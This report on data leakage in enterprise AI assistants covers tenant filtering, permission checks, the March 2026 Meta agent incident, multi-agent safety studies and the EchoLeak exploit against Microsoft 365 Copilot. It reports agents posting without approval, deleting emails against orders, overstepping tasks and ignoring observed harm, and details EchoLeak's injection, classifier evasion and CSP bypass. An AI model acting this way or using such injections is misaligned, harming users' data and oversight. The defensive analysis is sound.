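Without a filter, the assistant may well tell Alder's employee about Birch's discount. This leaks Birch's information and gives the employee a wrong answer, which they might quote to a customer. Filtering after ranking stops the leak, but the employee never learns that Alder's discount is about to end. If the assistant took only the top two passages, filtering afterwards would leave nothing, and the assistant might report that Alder has no such agreement. Filtering before ranking gives the model everything useful that Alder has.

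Developers can partly make up for a late filter by fetching more passages than they need. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many, using a database that could not filter during the search. They measured recall at 5, the share of relevant passages that appear among the final five.

| Passages in the index | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

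At 50,000 passages the filter still leaked nothing, but the search had become almost useless because other tenants' passages filled nearly all the places in the results before the filter removed them. The drop in recall would probably be gentler where tenants' files have less in common. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus, which they say keep recall at 1.000 at every size. Their own system checks the results again after the search, which gives some protection if the database's filter fails.

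A service could also give each tenant its own index, models and tools. This keeps tenants' files separate, but the cost grows with the number of tenants, even if most rarely run a query.

### What the filter stopped in tests

Arceo and Narsing tested their filter in OGX, an open-source system for running AI agents. They invented three tenants, finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each and some overlap in topics. They then sent 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents, and counted a leak if any forbidden passage came back. The filter reduced the share of probes that leaked from 98–100% to zero.

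The 98% to 100% leak rate comes from probes that asked for other tenants' documents, which a search with no filter should find. It does not show that nearly every ordinary question would leak. In a separate benchmark, search without a filter leaked on 52% of queries. That may be closer to the rate for ordinary questions, but the benchmark used artificial vectors that made the tenants' content look very alike, with a similarity of about 0.95.

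The researchers also sent 90 probes with injected instructions, such as claims to have a different role or attempts to exploit a debug mode. Without the filter, 56 or 72 of the 90 returned another tenant's text, depending on the set-up. Arceo and Narsing attribute these leaks to normal search, so the injected wording may have added little. With the filter, none of the 90 returned another tenant's text. The filter works before the model receives any passages, so instructions that make the model ignore its rules do not change what the database returns.

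The access filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer, so speed is no reason to leave such a filter out. Moving the work onto the service's own server added about three seconds per request. The filter blocked every probe with or without that move, but without it, the protection depended on the user's application calling the filtered search. Someone who altered the application could call an unfiltered search instead.

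Arceo and Narsing say their design guarantees zero leakage if the sign-in system matches each user to the right tenant, every document is labelled with its true owner, and the database applies the filter correctly. Their tests used a simple stand-in for the sign-in system. If Neely is right about Asana, its fault lay in the kind of code that must work for the guarantee to hold. Before each release, a supplier can test that code directly by placing a document with a unique phrase in one test account and searching for the phrase from another.

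### When several people read the answer

Filtering search results by the questioner's permissions is enough only if no one else will read the answer. Everyone in a shared chat sees the answer, so a passage is safe to use only if all of them may read it. Suppose a manager, an engineer and a contractor share a chat with an assistant, which finds four relevant passages.

| Passage | Manager | Engineer | Contractor |
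|---|---|---|---|
| Project timetable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier contract | Yes | Yes | No |
| Salary budget | Yes | No | No |
| Security review | No | Yes | Yes |

If the manager asks a question and the assistant checks only the manager's permissions, it can show the salary budget to the other two. This can happen without an attack, even though every permission in the table is correct. The assistant can safely use only passages that everyone present is allowed to see, so adding a person can never make more passages available. With all three present, it can use only the timetable, but without the contractor it could also use the supplier contract.

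The assistant also has to repeat the check as the conversation goes on. Arceo and Narsing warn that a long conversation can carry material forward without a new check at each turn. If the contractor joined late and asked for a summary of the chat, the assistant might include the supplier contract it had properly discussed with the others.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue in *Position* (2025) that this rule should apply to everyone who will receive an AI system's output, including the recipients of an email. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message telling her AI assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose the date with that number. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds the revenue, $7 million, in her mailbox and suggests meeting on May 7. Alice approves the draft, and Bob learns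 the revenue from the date.

Alice is allowed to read the revenue figure, so a filter on her permissions lets it through. A scan of the reply would find only a harmless date, and so would Alice if she reviewed it herself. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant also check Bob's permissions. Since Bob is not allowed to read the figure, the assistant either asks for Alice's consent or keeps the figure out of the model's input. It does not have to recognise the hidden instruction as an attack, which would be difficult because Alice's manager might ask for the same figure in an honest email.

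The rule would block a lot of normal work, because people often send emails to tell others things they cannot look up themselves. Even an honest reply to Bob might use Alice's calendar, which he probably cannot open. The assistant can solve this by asking Alice for consent, and she might become suspicious if it asked to include Project X's revenue in a note about a meeting. But if it asks many times a day, she may start approving requests without reading them. An assistant that sends mail without review has nobody to ask, so Bhatt and colleagues would have it leave out the restricted material.

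The paper describes the protection as provable, and it is, as long as the access lists are right. It acknowledges that lists can contain mistakes and change over time. If Bob works at the same company and someone has accidentally shared the revenue file with everyone there, he passes the check. The check also doesn't remove a planted document that everyone in the conversation is allowed to read.

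### Models trained on restricted files

If a company fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on restricted files, the model can repeat or paraphrase them, and search filters cannot prevent this. Bhatt and colleagues point out that data loss prevention (DLP) software cannot reliably catch it either, because the software cannot detect whether an answer came from training data that the user is not allowed to read.

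Other defences reduce the risk without removing it. A company can delete names and repeated text before training, but a confidential strategy often contains neither. It can also use differential privacy, which adds randomness during training to limit how much any single record affects the model. But a company secret may be spread over many related records, and according to Bhatt and colleagues, protecting them all together would degrade the model too much for it to be useful.

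They instead propose that a company give a fine-tuned model to a user only if that user may read every document in its training data. This forces a choice between training on more documents and serving more people. In an invented company with 1,000 employees, everyone can read 2,000 general documents, the 200 engineers can also read 3,000 technical ones, and the five lawyers can also read 500 legal ones.

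| Who gets the model | Documents it may learn from | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 employees | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| The 200 engineers | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The 5 lawyers | 2,500 | 12,500 |

Bhatt and colleagues treat the access lists as a graph, with a line between a person and each document that the person may read. A safe choice is a biclique, which is a group of people and a group of documents with every possible line between them. The last column of the table counts those lines. Finding the biclique with the most lines is computationally hard in a large organisation, so the researchers use a shortcut:

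1. Take one of the access lists already in use.
2. Collect every document that everyone on the list may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Repeat this for each different list and keep the result with the most lines.

Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on a company's own files. In the invented company, the method would choose the model for all employees. That model would learn nothing from the technical documents, so a model for the engineers might be more valuable. An administrator can instead choose the engineers directly, and the software only has to find the documents they are all allowed to read.

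Changes in permissions are harder to handle with a model trained on the documents than with search. A search filter can apply a new access list to the next question. If one engineer loses access to one of the 5,000 documents, the rule bars that engineer from the whole model until the company retrains it without that document. Bhatt and colleagues list changing permissions as an unsolved problem.

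### Letting a model judge access

Fixed rules work only if somebody keeps an up-to-date record of who may read what. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested a more flexible approach, in which a language model judges access from a written description of each role. An administrator could then change what a role may see by rewriting a few sentences.

Their system, also called ARBITER, first uses a language model to work out which roles might reasonably ask a question, and blocks the question if the user's role is not among them. The search then adds the role to the question to favour suitable passages. The model writes an answer, and a second model checks it against the retrieved text. Finally, the first model judges whether someone in that role may see the answer.

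Companies rarely release suitable data, so the researchers used Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game in which each class of character can cast only certain spells. The classes served as roles and 603 spell descriptions as documents. The system was supposed to block 261 of the 389 test questions and answer the other 128. It made the right decision 75% to 82% of the time with three of the four language models tested, and 85% with the best one. A fixed filter that matched roles to tags on the documents reached 91% when the same model wrote the answers.

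An accuracy of 85% means 150 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, but it doesn't show how many are leaks and how many are needless refusals. Lorenzo and colleagues also report that 87% of ARBITER's blocks were justified and that it caught 91% of the forbidden questions. For the fixed filter, the figures are 89% and 98%. With these figures, one can estimate how many mistakes of each kind there would be in 1,000 questions with the same mix as in the test.

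| Method | Forbidden questions let through | Legitimate questions blocked | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | About 60 | About 90 | About 150 |
| Fixed filter | About 13 | About 80 | About 95 |

The difference in accuracy is only six percentage points, but ARBITER let through between four and five times as many forbidden questions.

At a real company, most questions would probably be legitimate. If only 50 in 1,000 were forbidden and ARBITER's error rates stayed the same, it would let through four or five forbidden questions. It would also block about 260 of the 950 legitimate ones, and employees would complain about those refusals long before anyone noticed the leaks.

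Someone deliberately looking for a leak could also rephrase a question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 61% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Rewording a question does not weaken a fixed filter on the search, because the owner's mark on a document stays the same.

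The fixed filter's 91% probably understates how well fixed rules would protect a company's private files. Some of its mistakes happened because the model answered from what it had learned about Dungeons & Dragons in training, and others because the search missed a relevant document. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks, but their result isn't directly comparable with the 91% because they counted forbidden passages in the search results, while Lorenzo and colleagues judged how the system handled each question.

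Lorenzo and colleagues say their system is not ready for deployment and might never suit classified documents or tightly regulated financial data. They did not measure the delay its extra stages add. They present it as a supplement to role-based access control. It makes most sense behind a fixed search filter, because a mistaken approval then cannot bring back a passage the filter has removed. Even then, at the error rates in the test, it would turn away more than a quarter of legitimate questions.

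## An agent's bad advice at Meta: harm without an attacker

A search filter limits what an assistant can retrieve, but it doesn't stop an employee from acting on the assistant's bad advice. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta followed an AI agent's wrong answer to a technical question. For almost two hours afterwards, Meta staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to see, and no account of the incident mentions an attacker.

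### What happened, and what Meta confirmed

The Information first reported the events on March 18, using internal messages and an incident report, and said they had happened the week before. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. Meta compared the agent to OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model act on a user's behalf. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), it should have shown the answer only to the engineer.

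The person who asked the question followed the advice. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* describes the result as a "domino effect" that opened the data to other engineers. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale.

Nobody has published the question, the answer or the change the questioner made, so it is unclear whether the advice concerned permissions directly or exposed the data as a side effect of something else. Meta has confirmed only part of the account.

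| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The incident happened, and "no user data was mishandled" | Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton |
| The agent only posted an answer, and a footer marked it as a bot's | Clayton |
| The agent posted without its user's approval | The Information, from internal documents |
| Unauthorised staff could see company and user data | The Information, from internal documents |
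| The exposure lasted about two hours | Press accounts of The Information's report |
| Other security problems contributed | Meta's internal report, according to Engadget |
| There was no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access | An unnamed source, according to Engadget |

If unauthorised staff could see user data, Meta's statement is true only if "mishandled" means something like "misused". Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) attributes the report of other security problems to an employee who spoke to The Information, and says these problems made the incident more severe. They might matter a great deal, but nobody has said what they were.

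### Whether the agent bypassed access controls

Some later accounts give the agent a larger role. *Meta’s AI Agent Misfire Spills Data Across the Workforce*, published by the security vendor PointGuard AI, claims that the agent's response bypassed access restrictions and that the agent retrieved the sensitive data itself. Information Age wrote that the agent "inadvertently provided access". VentureBeat reported that the agent had privileged access and passed every identity check, but acknowledged that nobody had publicly explained the incident in forensic detail.

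The original reporting does not support this. The Information reported that the agent analysed a question and posted advice, and Clayton also said it did nothing more. The data became visible after a person acted on the advice. The confusion may have started with The Information's opening sentence, which says the agent caused the exposure by "taking action without approval". The unapproved action was the forum post. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* repeats the phrase, which a reader could easily take to mean that the agent had opened the data.

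There is no sign that anyone tricked this agent into misusing its authority, although VentureBeat also calls the incident a case of the confused deputy. The person who asked the question was closer to Hardy's compiler, because they had real authority to change Meta's systems and got a bad instruction from elsewhere. An attacker who could get false advice posted on the forum might have caused the same exposure on purpose.

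Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, gave an explanation that fits the evidence better. He said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent did not need privileged access, only a human who trusted its output. Clayton described the agent as working within a secure development environment. Such an environment can limit what an agent changes, but people can still act on the agent's answer.

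A month earlier, another agent had done damage directly. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and told it to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting them anyway and ignored her when she told it to stop, until she ran to her computer and halted it. According to VentureBeat, which could not verify the incident, Yue blamed the software for shortening the agent's working text and dropping her instruction. If so, her only safeguard was an instruction that the software could drop from the model's input.

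### Could a person have given the same bad advice?

According to The Verge's summary, Meta argued that the agent had only given inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done. Clayton added that the engineer knew the answer came from a bot and could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

The first point is true, since people do post wrong answers on company forums and others follow them. But it shows only that a human could have made the mistake, not how likely that was. Meta hasn't published a comparison of how often its agents and its engineers give wrong answers. As The Verge points out, a person might have tested the advice further or thought harder before sharing it.

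The agent also removed a chance to catch the error. If it had shown its answer only to the colleague, that engineer could have corrected it or decided not to post it. The Verge says it is unclear whether the colleague planned to post the answer, and they might have posted it anyway, but a person would have had to make that choice before the questioner saw the advice.

Clayton's argument about the questioner is weaker. People ask technical questions because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to notice a wrong one. The footer showed where the advice came from, but not whether anyone had tested it. If one engineer's mistake can expose user data at Meta for two hours, the system is fragile no matter who gave the advice. The other security problems in Meta's internal report also suggest that the system is fragile.

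In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported a later internal exposure at Meta, in which anyone inside the company could open data collected from employees' laptops. The data was believed to include keystrokes and screen contents. Meta was still investigating, so the case does not establish how much difference an agent makes.

### When an agent causes harm within its permissions

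Nine days before The Information's story, Anthropic (2026) told NIST that its security frameworks did not cover this kind of failure. Anthropic argued that the frameworks address only outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse the system, so they have no category for an uncompromised agent like this one.

In one of its examples, an agent barred from the company's human resources system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a budget gives the total pay of a four-person team as $520,000, and the company's website names the four. Three offer letters show salaries of $120,000, $125,000 and $140,000. The agent can subtract these from the total to find that the fourth person earns $135,000, although no document it read contains that figure.

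A filter that checks each document separately would let all of this through. Anthropic says nothing malfunctioned in such cases, but the offer letters look like ordinary oversharing. Moving them to a restricted folder would prevent this particular calculation, though a company cannot foresee every combination of harmless documents that reveals something private.

In another example, a user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes every email that fits either one. If the mailbox holds 1,000 emails from the last month and 200 from that person, with 30 in both groups, the agent deletes 1,170 emails instead of the 30 the user meant. Anthropic says the user made no error, which is debatable because many people would read the request as the agent did. Anthropic's third agent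 has no access to email but gets a message to someone by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

Anthropic's legal argument concerns the US government's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". An agent that a company has properly deployed arguably has lawful authority, because it used access that the user granted. The salary calculation also does not breach confidentiality in the technical sense, because the agent was allowed to read every document.

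The full definition, which NIST reproduces in its glossary, also covers violations of security and acceptable use policies. A company with a policy against working out colleagues' pay could therefore record the salary case as an incident. But it would need to have written that policy in advance, and Anthropic is concerned that agents find routes nobody thought to forbid.

NIST had also named uncompromised models as a risk in the request that Anthropic was answering. Anthropic's case is stronger against NIST's existing guides. The guide to handling incidents gives seven examples, and each begins with "an attacker". The guide to misuse excludes accidental harm to public safety. A draft of another guide listed badly specified goals as a risk, but NIST removed them from the final version. Anthropic asked NIST to develop shared terms for these failures but accepted that no definition could draw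 a sharp line, because the same action may be resourceful in one company and harmful in another.

The Meta incident only partly fits Anthropic's category. The agent was uncompromised, as far as anyone has reported, and it was evidently able to post on the forum. But the result was an ordinary exposure of data to people who had no right to see it, which Meta's existing severity scale already covered. A new category would mainly help companies record how such an exposure began.

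OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep working. If the supplier is approved and the price is within the agent's spending limit, the payment passes every check, but the renewal still commits the company to a contract that nobody authorised.

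OpenAI expects that an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, and that conventional software would stop because the renewal falls outside its rules. Some employees would renew without asking, but the comparison still shows that the payment checks didn't test whether renewing the subscription was part of the agent's task. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. That also limits the damage an agent can do if it is wrong.

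This remedy suits the invoice case better than the salary case. Signing a contract is a distinct action that software can hold until a manager approves it. Working out a salary requires only reading and arithmetic, so there may be no step to hold for approval. At Meta, the colleague had asked for an analysis and the agent also published it on the forum, so the forum post was the step that could have been held.

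### Why teams of agents checked less

Companies also divide work among several agents, which could in theory catch each other's mistakes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that teams often made less safe choices than a single agent running on the same model. They attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, a term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it.

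The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders. The manager split the job into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders could not message each other. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs of each set-up per model.

In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

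The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no software could meet both targets. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 patients, which would miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

In the other programming task, the agents built a program that recommends 50 news articles from a set of 90. The recommendations had to contain at most 5% misinformation and get at least five million views, but the most popular articles were mostly false. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points the teams' safety scores fell below a single agent's.

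| Model | Sepsis cases caught | News safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 lower | 3 lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 lower | 17 lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 lower | 12 lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 lower | 14 lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 lower | 15 lower |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did. But the same model had the smallest gap on the news task. So a company can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different job.

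To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the records of each run. It noted whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, seen that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though each team had nine agents. Some agents saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Companies often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, but here that meant no agent took responsibility for the software as a whole.

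The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explained. Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. Adjusting for testing reduced the difference to 18.4 points, also adjusting for whether an agent had noticed harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempts to fix the problem reduced it to 3.9. Together the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, and failing to act seems to have mattered at least as much as failing to check.

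That figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. The model reading the records also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which could be chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a weak explanation for the news results, though a good one for the sepsis results.

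The researchers also tried changing how the teams worked. The next table gives the average improvement in the safety score over the basic team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison.

| Set-up | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
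| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the software or noticed harm, so the researchers infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own parts. Using both the document and the lead was the most reliable approach, although on the news task it recovered only about two thirds of the gap.

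Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. Unlike those coders, the safety lead was the only agent with its job, so it could not rely on another agent to do it.

The researchers found a similar pattern when agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful requests such as getting around sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent, while most other models showed smaller gaps. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 teams' scores above the single agent's. All these results come from Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

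## EchoLeak: an email that could make Copilot leak data

Unlike the failures at Asana and Meta, which needed no attacker, EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by sending an employee one email. Aim Labs, the research team of the security startup Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. Both companies made it public on June 11. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

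The full fix took five months, according to Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, who called that "on the (very) high side" in an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft tried a repair in April, then found further problems in May. Gruss said the flaw was so unfamiliar that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

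### What the attacker and the victim had to do

The attacker only had to get an email delivered. The email could come from any address, according to Ravia (2025), who headed the research team, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attacker did not need an account at the company or access to Copilot, which only employees can use. The email was plain text without an infected attachment, so ordinary mail security had little to detect.

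Security researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The email took effect only when the victim, using Copilot as usual, asked a question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for an answer. Ravia's more technical account ties the attack to the user's question, though Gruss told Goldman that Copilot scans mail in the background, which might suggest that the email could act by itself.

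The attacker therefore had to make retrieval likely. Copilot's search matches by meaning, so a short email about one subject would be retrieved only for questions close to that subject. Aim wrote a long email with many sections. Each was presented as a guide to a common office matter, such as leave or onboarding new staff, and repeated the same instructions. Search software that splits documents into passages would store these sections separately, giving the email many chances to match. In Aim's demonstration, questions on various topics retrieved the email, but Ravia gives no success rate. A real attacker could not have known whether or when a particular employee would ask a suitable question.

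### How the email got past each safeguard

Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection and keep it away from the model. Aim got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, with no mention of AI or Copilot. Ordinary business email is full of requests, so a classifier cannot reject every message that tells the reader to do something. If a company received 50,000 outside emails a day and its classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the honest ones, it would keep about 500 legitimate emails a day from Copilot. Ravia adds that good collections of real attacks, which developers need to train classifiers, are scarce.

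Once the model followed the instructions, the attacker needed a way to get the data out, and a web address can carry it. When someone clicks a link, the browser sends the full address to the website's server, and the site's owner can read it in the log. If the model has added a confidential figure to the end of the address, the owner can read that too.

Copilot had a filter to remove links to outside websites from its answers before the user could click them. The model writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The filter recognised Markdown links written the usual way, with the address next to the words that the user clicks, but missed links with the address on a separate line. The chat window displayed both as working links. This was an ordinary programming error that a program without AI could also have had.

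The victim would still have had to click the link. An image needs no click, because a browser fetches images automatically when it displays a page. The filter also missed images written in the alternative notation, so Copilot's answer could contain an image whose address pointed to the attacker's server and included the stolen data.

Another safeguard initially blocked the attack. Copilot's web page gave the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), a list of the websites from which it may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser refused to contact it. Aim encountered this policy during the original research, although TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* implies that Microsoft introduced it after EchoLeak.

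The list did include Microsoft's own services, and some of them fetch other web addresses on request. Aim first found such a service in SharePoint, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found one in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, that required no action from the victim. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The policy couldn't prevent this because it restricts only what the browser contacts, not what Microsoft's servers contact afterwards. This made Teams a confused deputy, a trusted program that the attacker used to make a request the browser had refused.

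Copilot normally lists the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the victim. The email contained an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it off the list. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on the published material, that the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which are guaranteed to stop a particular attack. The classifier is probabilistic. Microsoft expects some injections to get through and relies on deterministic blocks to prevent harm. It had already blocked a leak through Markdown images, reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger. But a deterministic block stops only the cases its rule covers. At the time of EchoLeak, the link filter did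 not cover one notation, and the CSP did not cover requests made by Microsoft's own servers.

### LLM scope violation

Aim calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model). Ravia defines it as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was the outside email, and the trusted data was everything else in Copilot's input, such as internal files and earlier messages in the chat.

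A scope violation is narrower than prompt injection. If an email makes Copilot write its summary in rhyme, that is an injection but not a scope violation, because the instructions affect only how Copilot presents the email. If the email makes Copilot search the user's other documents for a password, that is both. Ravia regards a scope violation as a breach of least privilege, since a message from outside the company should not be able to draw on data from inside it.

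Copilot was allowed to read both the email and the private documents, and the access control lists worked correctly. Goldman describes the violation as tricking a model into reaching data beyond what it is authorised to handle, which could wrongly suggest that Copilot opened files the employee could not. The failure came from combining the email with the documents, because nothing in the model's input enforced a boundary between them. Gruss said the basic design flaw is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

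The term is useful for describing what went wrong, but it isn't a simple test for attacks. An honest supplier may write, "Please check this invoice against our contract." That request also comes from outside and refers to private data. If the employee asks Copilot to make the check, there is consent and no violation, but software that looks only at the email cannot distinguish this case from an attack.

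Checking the permissions of everyone who receives an answer, as Bhatt and colleagues propose for email, would not have been enough either. Only the employee read Copilot's answer, and the employee was allowed to see all of it. The check would have caught EchoLeak only if the software had also treated a request for an outside image as a message to whoever runs the server hosting that image.

### What the victim's permissions added to the loss

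According to Ravia, the attack could take anything in the model's input. This included the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the company. The employee could open more than this, because Copilot retrieves only some of the available material for each question. An image's web address also has limited room, so a single image is better suited to carrying a password or a few sentences than a long report. But the attacker did not need to know what the company held, because the email could have the model choose the most sensitive item.

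Copilot can search whatever the user has permission to see, so oversharing increased how much data could leak. If Brenda, the fictional purchasing employee, asked about her first-quarter goals, Copilot might retrieve both the overshared restructuring plan and the attacker's email. The plan's main points could then leak outside the company.

If an administrator had made the human resources site private, an attack through Brenda could not have reached the plan. It could still have reached supplier prices, which she needs for her job. The attacker could also have emailed the human resources director, who needs access to the plan. With tighter permissions, the plan could have leaked through only a few people rather than anyone in the workforce.

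Ravia says that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Settings could still have limited the data it could take, and Microsoft names detailed permissions, sensitivity labels and DLP rules as ways to do this.

### Whether it was the first real-world exploit

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Aim did attack a production system, the Copilot that companies were using with Microsoft's safeguards in place, rather than a copy built for an experiment.

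Nobody has found any malicious use of the flaw. Microsoft told Goldman that Aim had reported it before it affected customers. Three days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded exploitation of the flaw as "none", according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). This is good evidence but not proof, because the attack left the victim with little to notice. Microsoft was best placed to look for traces, since the data would have passed through Teams, but it did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it had checked.

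The word "first" also needs qualifying. Reddy and Gujral write that prompt injection was largely theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed breaches, but EchoLeak was not a confirmed breach either. If a demonstration against a live product is enough to count, EchoLeak had many predecessors. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post named after Aim's article, the programmer Willison (2025) called it an extended version of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Rehberger's report to Microsoft shows that leaking data through an image was not new either.

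Ravia claims more specifically that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious document or page, or let the attacker take only very limited data. EchoLeak had neither restriction. It was probably the first published attack in which an outsider could take data from a widely used company assistant while an employee used it normally.

### What the proposed fixes would cost

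Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any of the three prevents this kind of theft, but each also helps make an assistant useful. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* likewise describes a "fundamental trade-off" between giving AI systems documents to work from and exposing them to attacks in those documents.

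Reddy and Gujral propose fixes for all three parts. They ran no experiments, so their ratings of the fixes are reasoned predictions, although they mention "our tests" in one sentence.

Their mildest proposal is to put tags around outside text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. This barely limits Copilot, which can still use the text as information, but it works only if the model follows the instruction. Microsoft already uses a similar method called Spotlighting, which can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between the words, or encode the whole text so that it looks different from the user's request. Microsoft acknowledges that these versions differ in how well they prevent injection and how much they affect the model's work on the text.

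Under a stricter rule, Copilot would answer from internal sources unless the user explicitly asked for outside ones, such as external emails, and it would not mix the two. Reddy and Gujral say this rule would make EchoLeak fail by design, although their own table lists it as unable to stop a zero-click leak. Their text is more convincing than the table, provided that software separates the sources before the model receives anything.

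The strict rule would make Copilot much less useful to someone who deals with other companies. An employee who asks what the company agreed with a supplier about late deliveries may need both the contract and the supplier's emails. Under the rule, she would have to ask about each separately and compare the answers herself. Her outside mail would also remain at risk, because a request for supplier emails could retrieve the attacker's message along with a confidential offer from someone else. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches included options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

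Preventing data from leaving would probably disrupt work less. Copilot could remove all links to unapproved websites, however they are written, and load images only through a company server that rejects addresses it hasn't signed. An employee looking for a hotel's booking page would have to search for it, but few office questions need an outside image. Reddy and Gujral also suggest blocking answers that contain long, random-looking strings, which may be encoded data, but this could block answers with tracking numbers or software keys too.

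They expect lists of approved addresses, a strict CSP and signed image addresses to all stop a zero-click leak. EchoLeak got through a CSP, so a strict one must not allow any service that will fetch an address for someone else. This may be difficult for Microsoft because Copilot displays material from many Microsoft services. Blocking the leak also doesn't stop the injection itself. An email could still make Copilot give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier, since that requires no outside connection.

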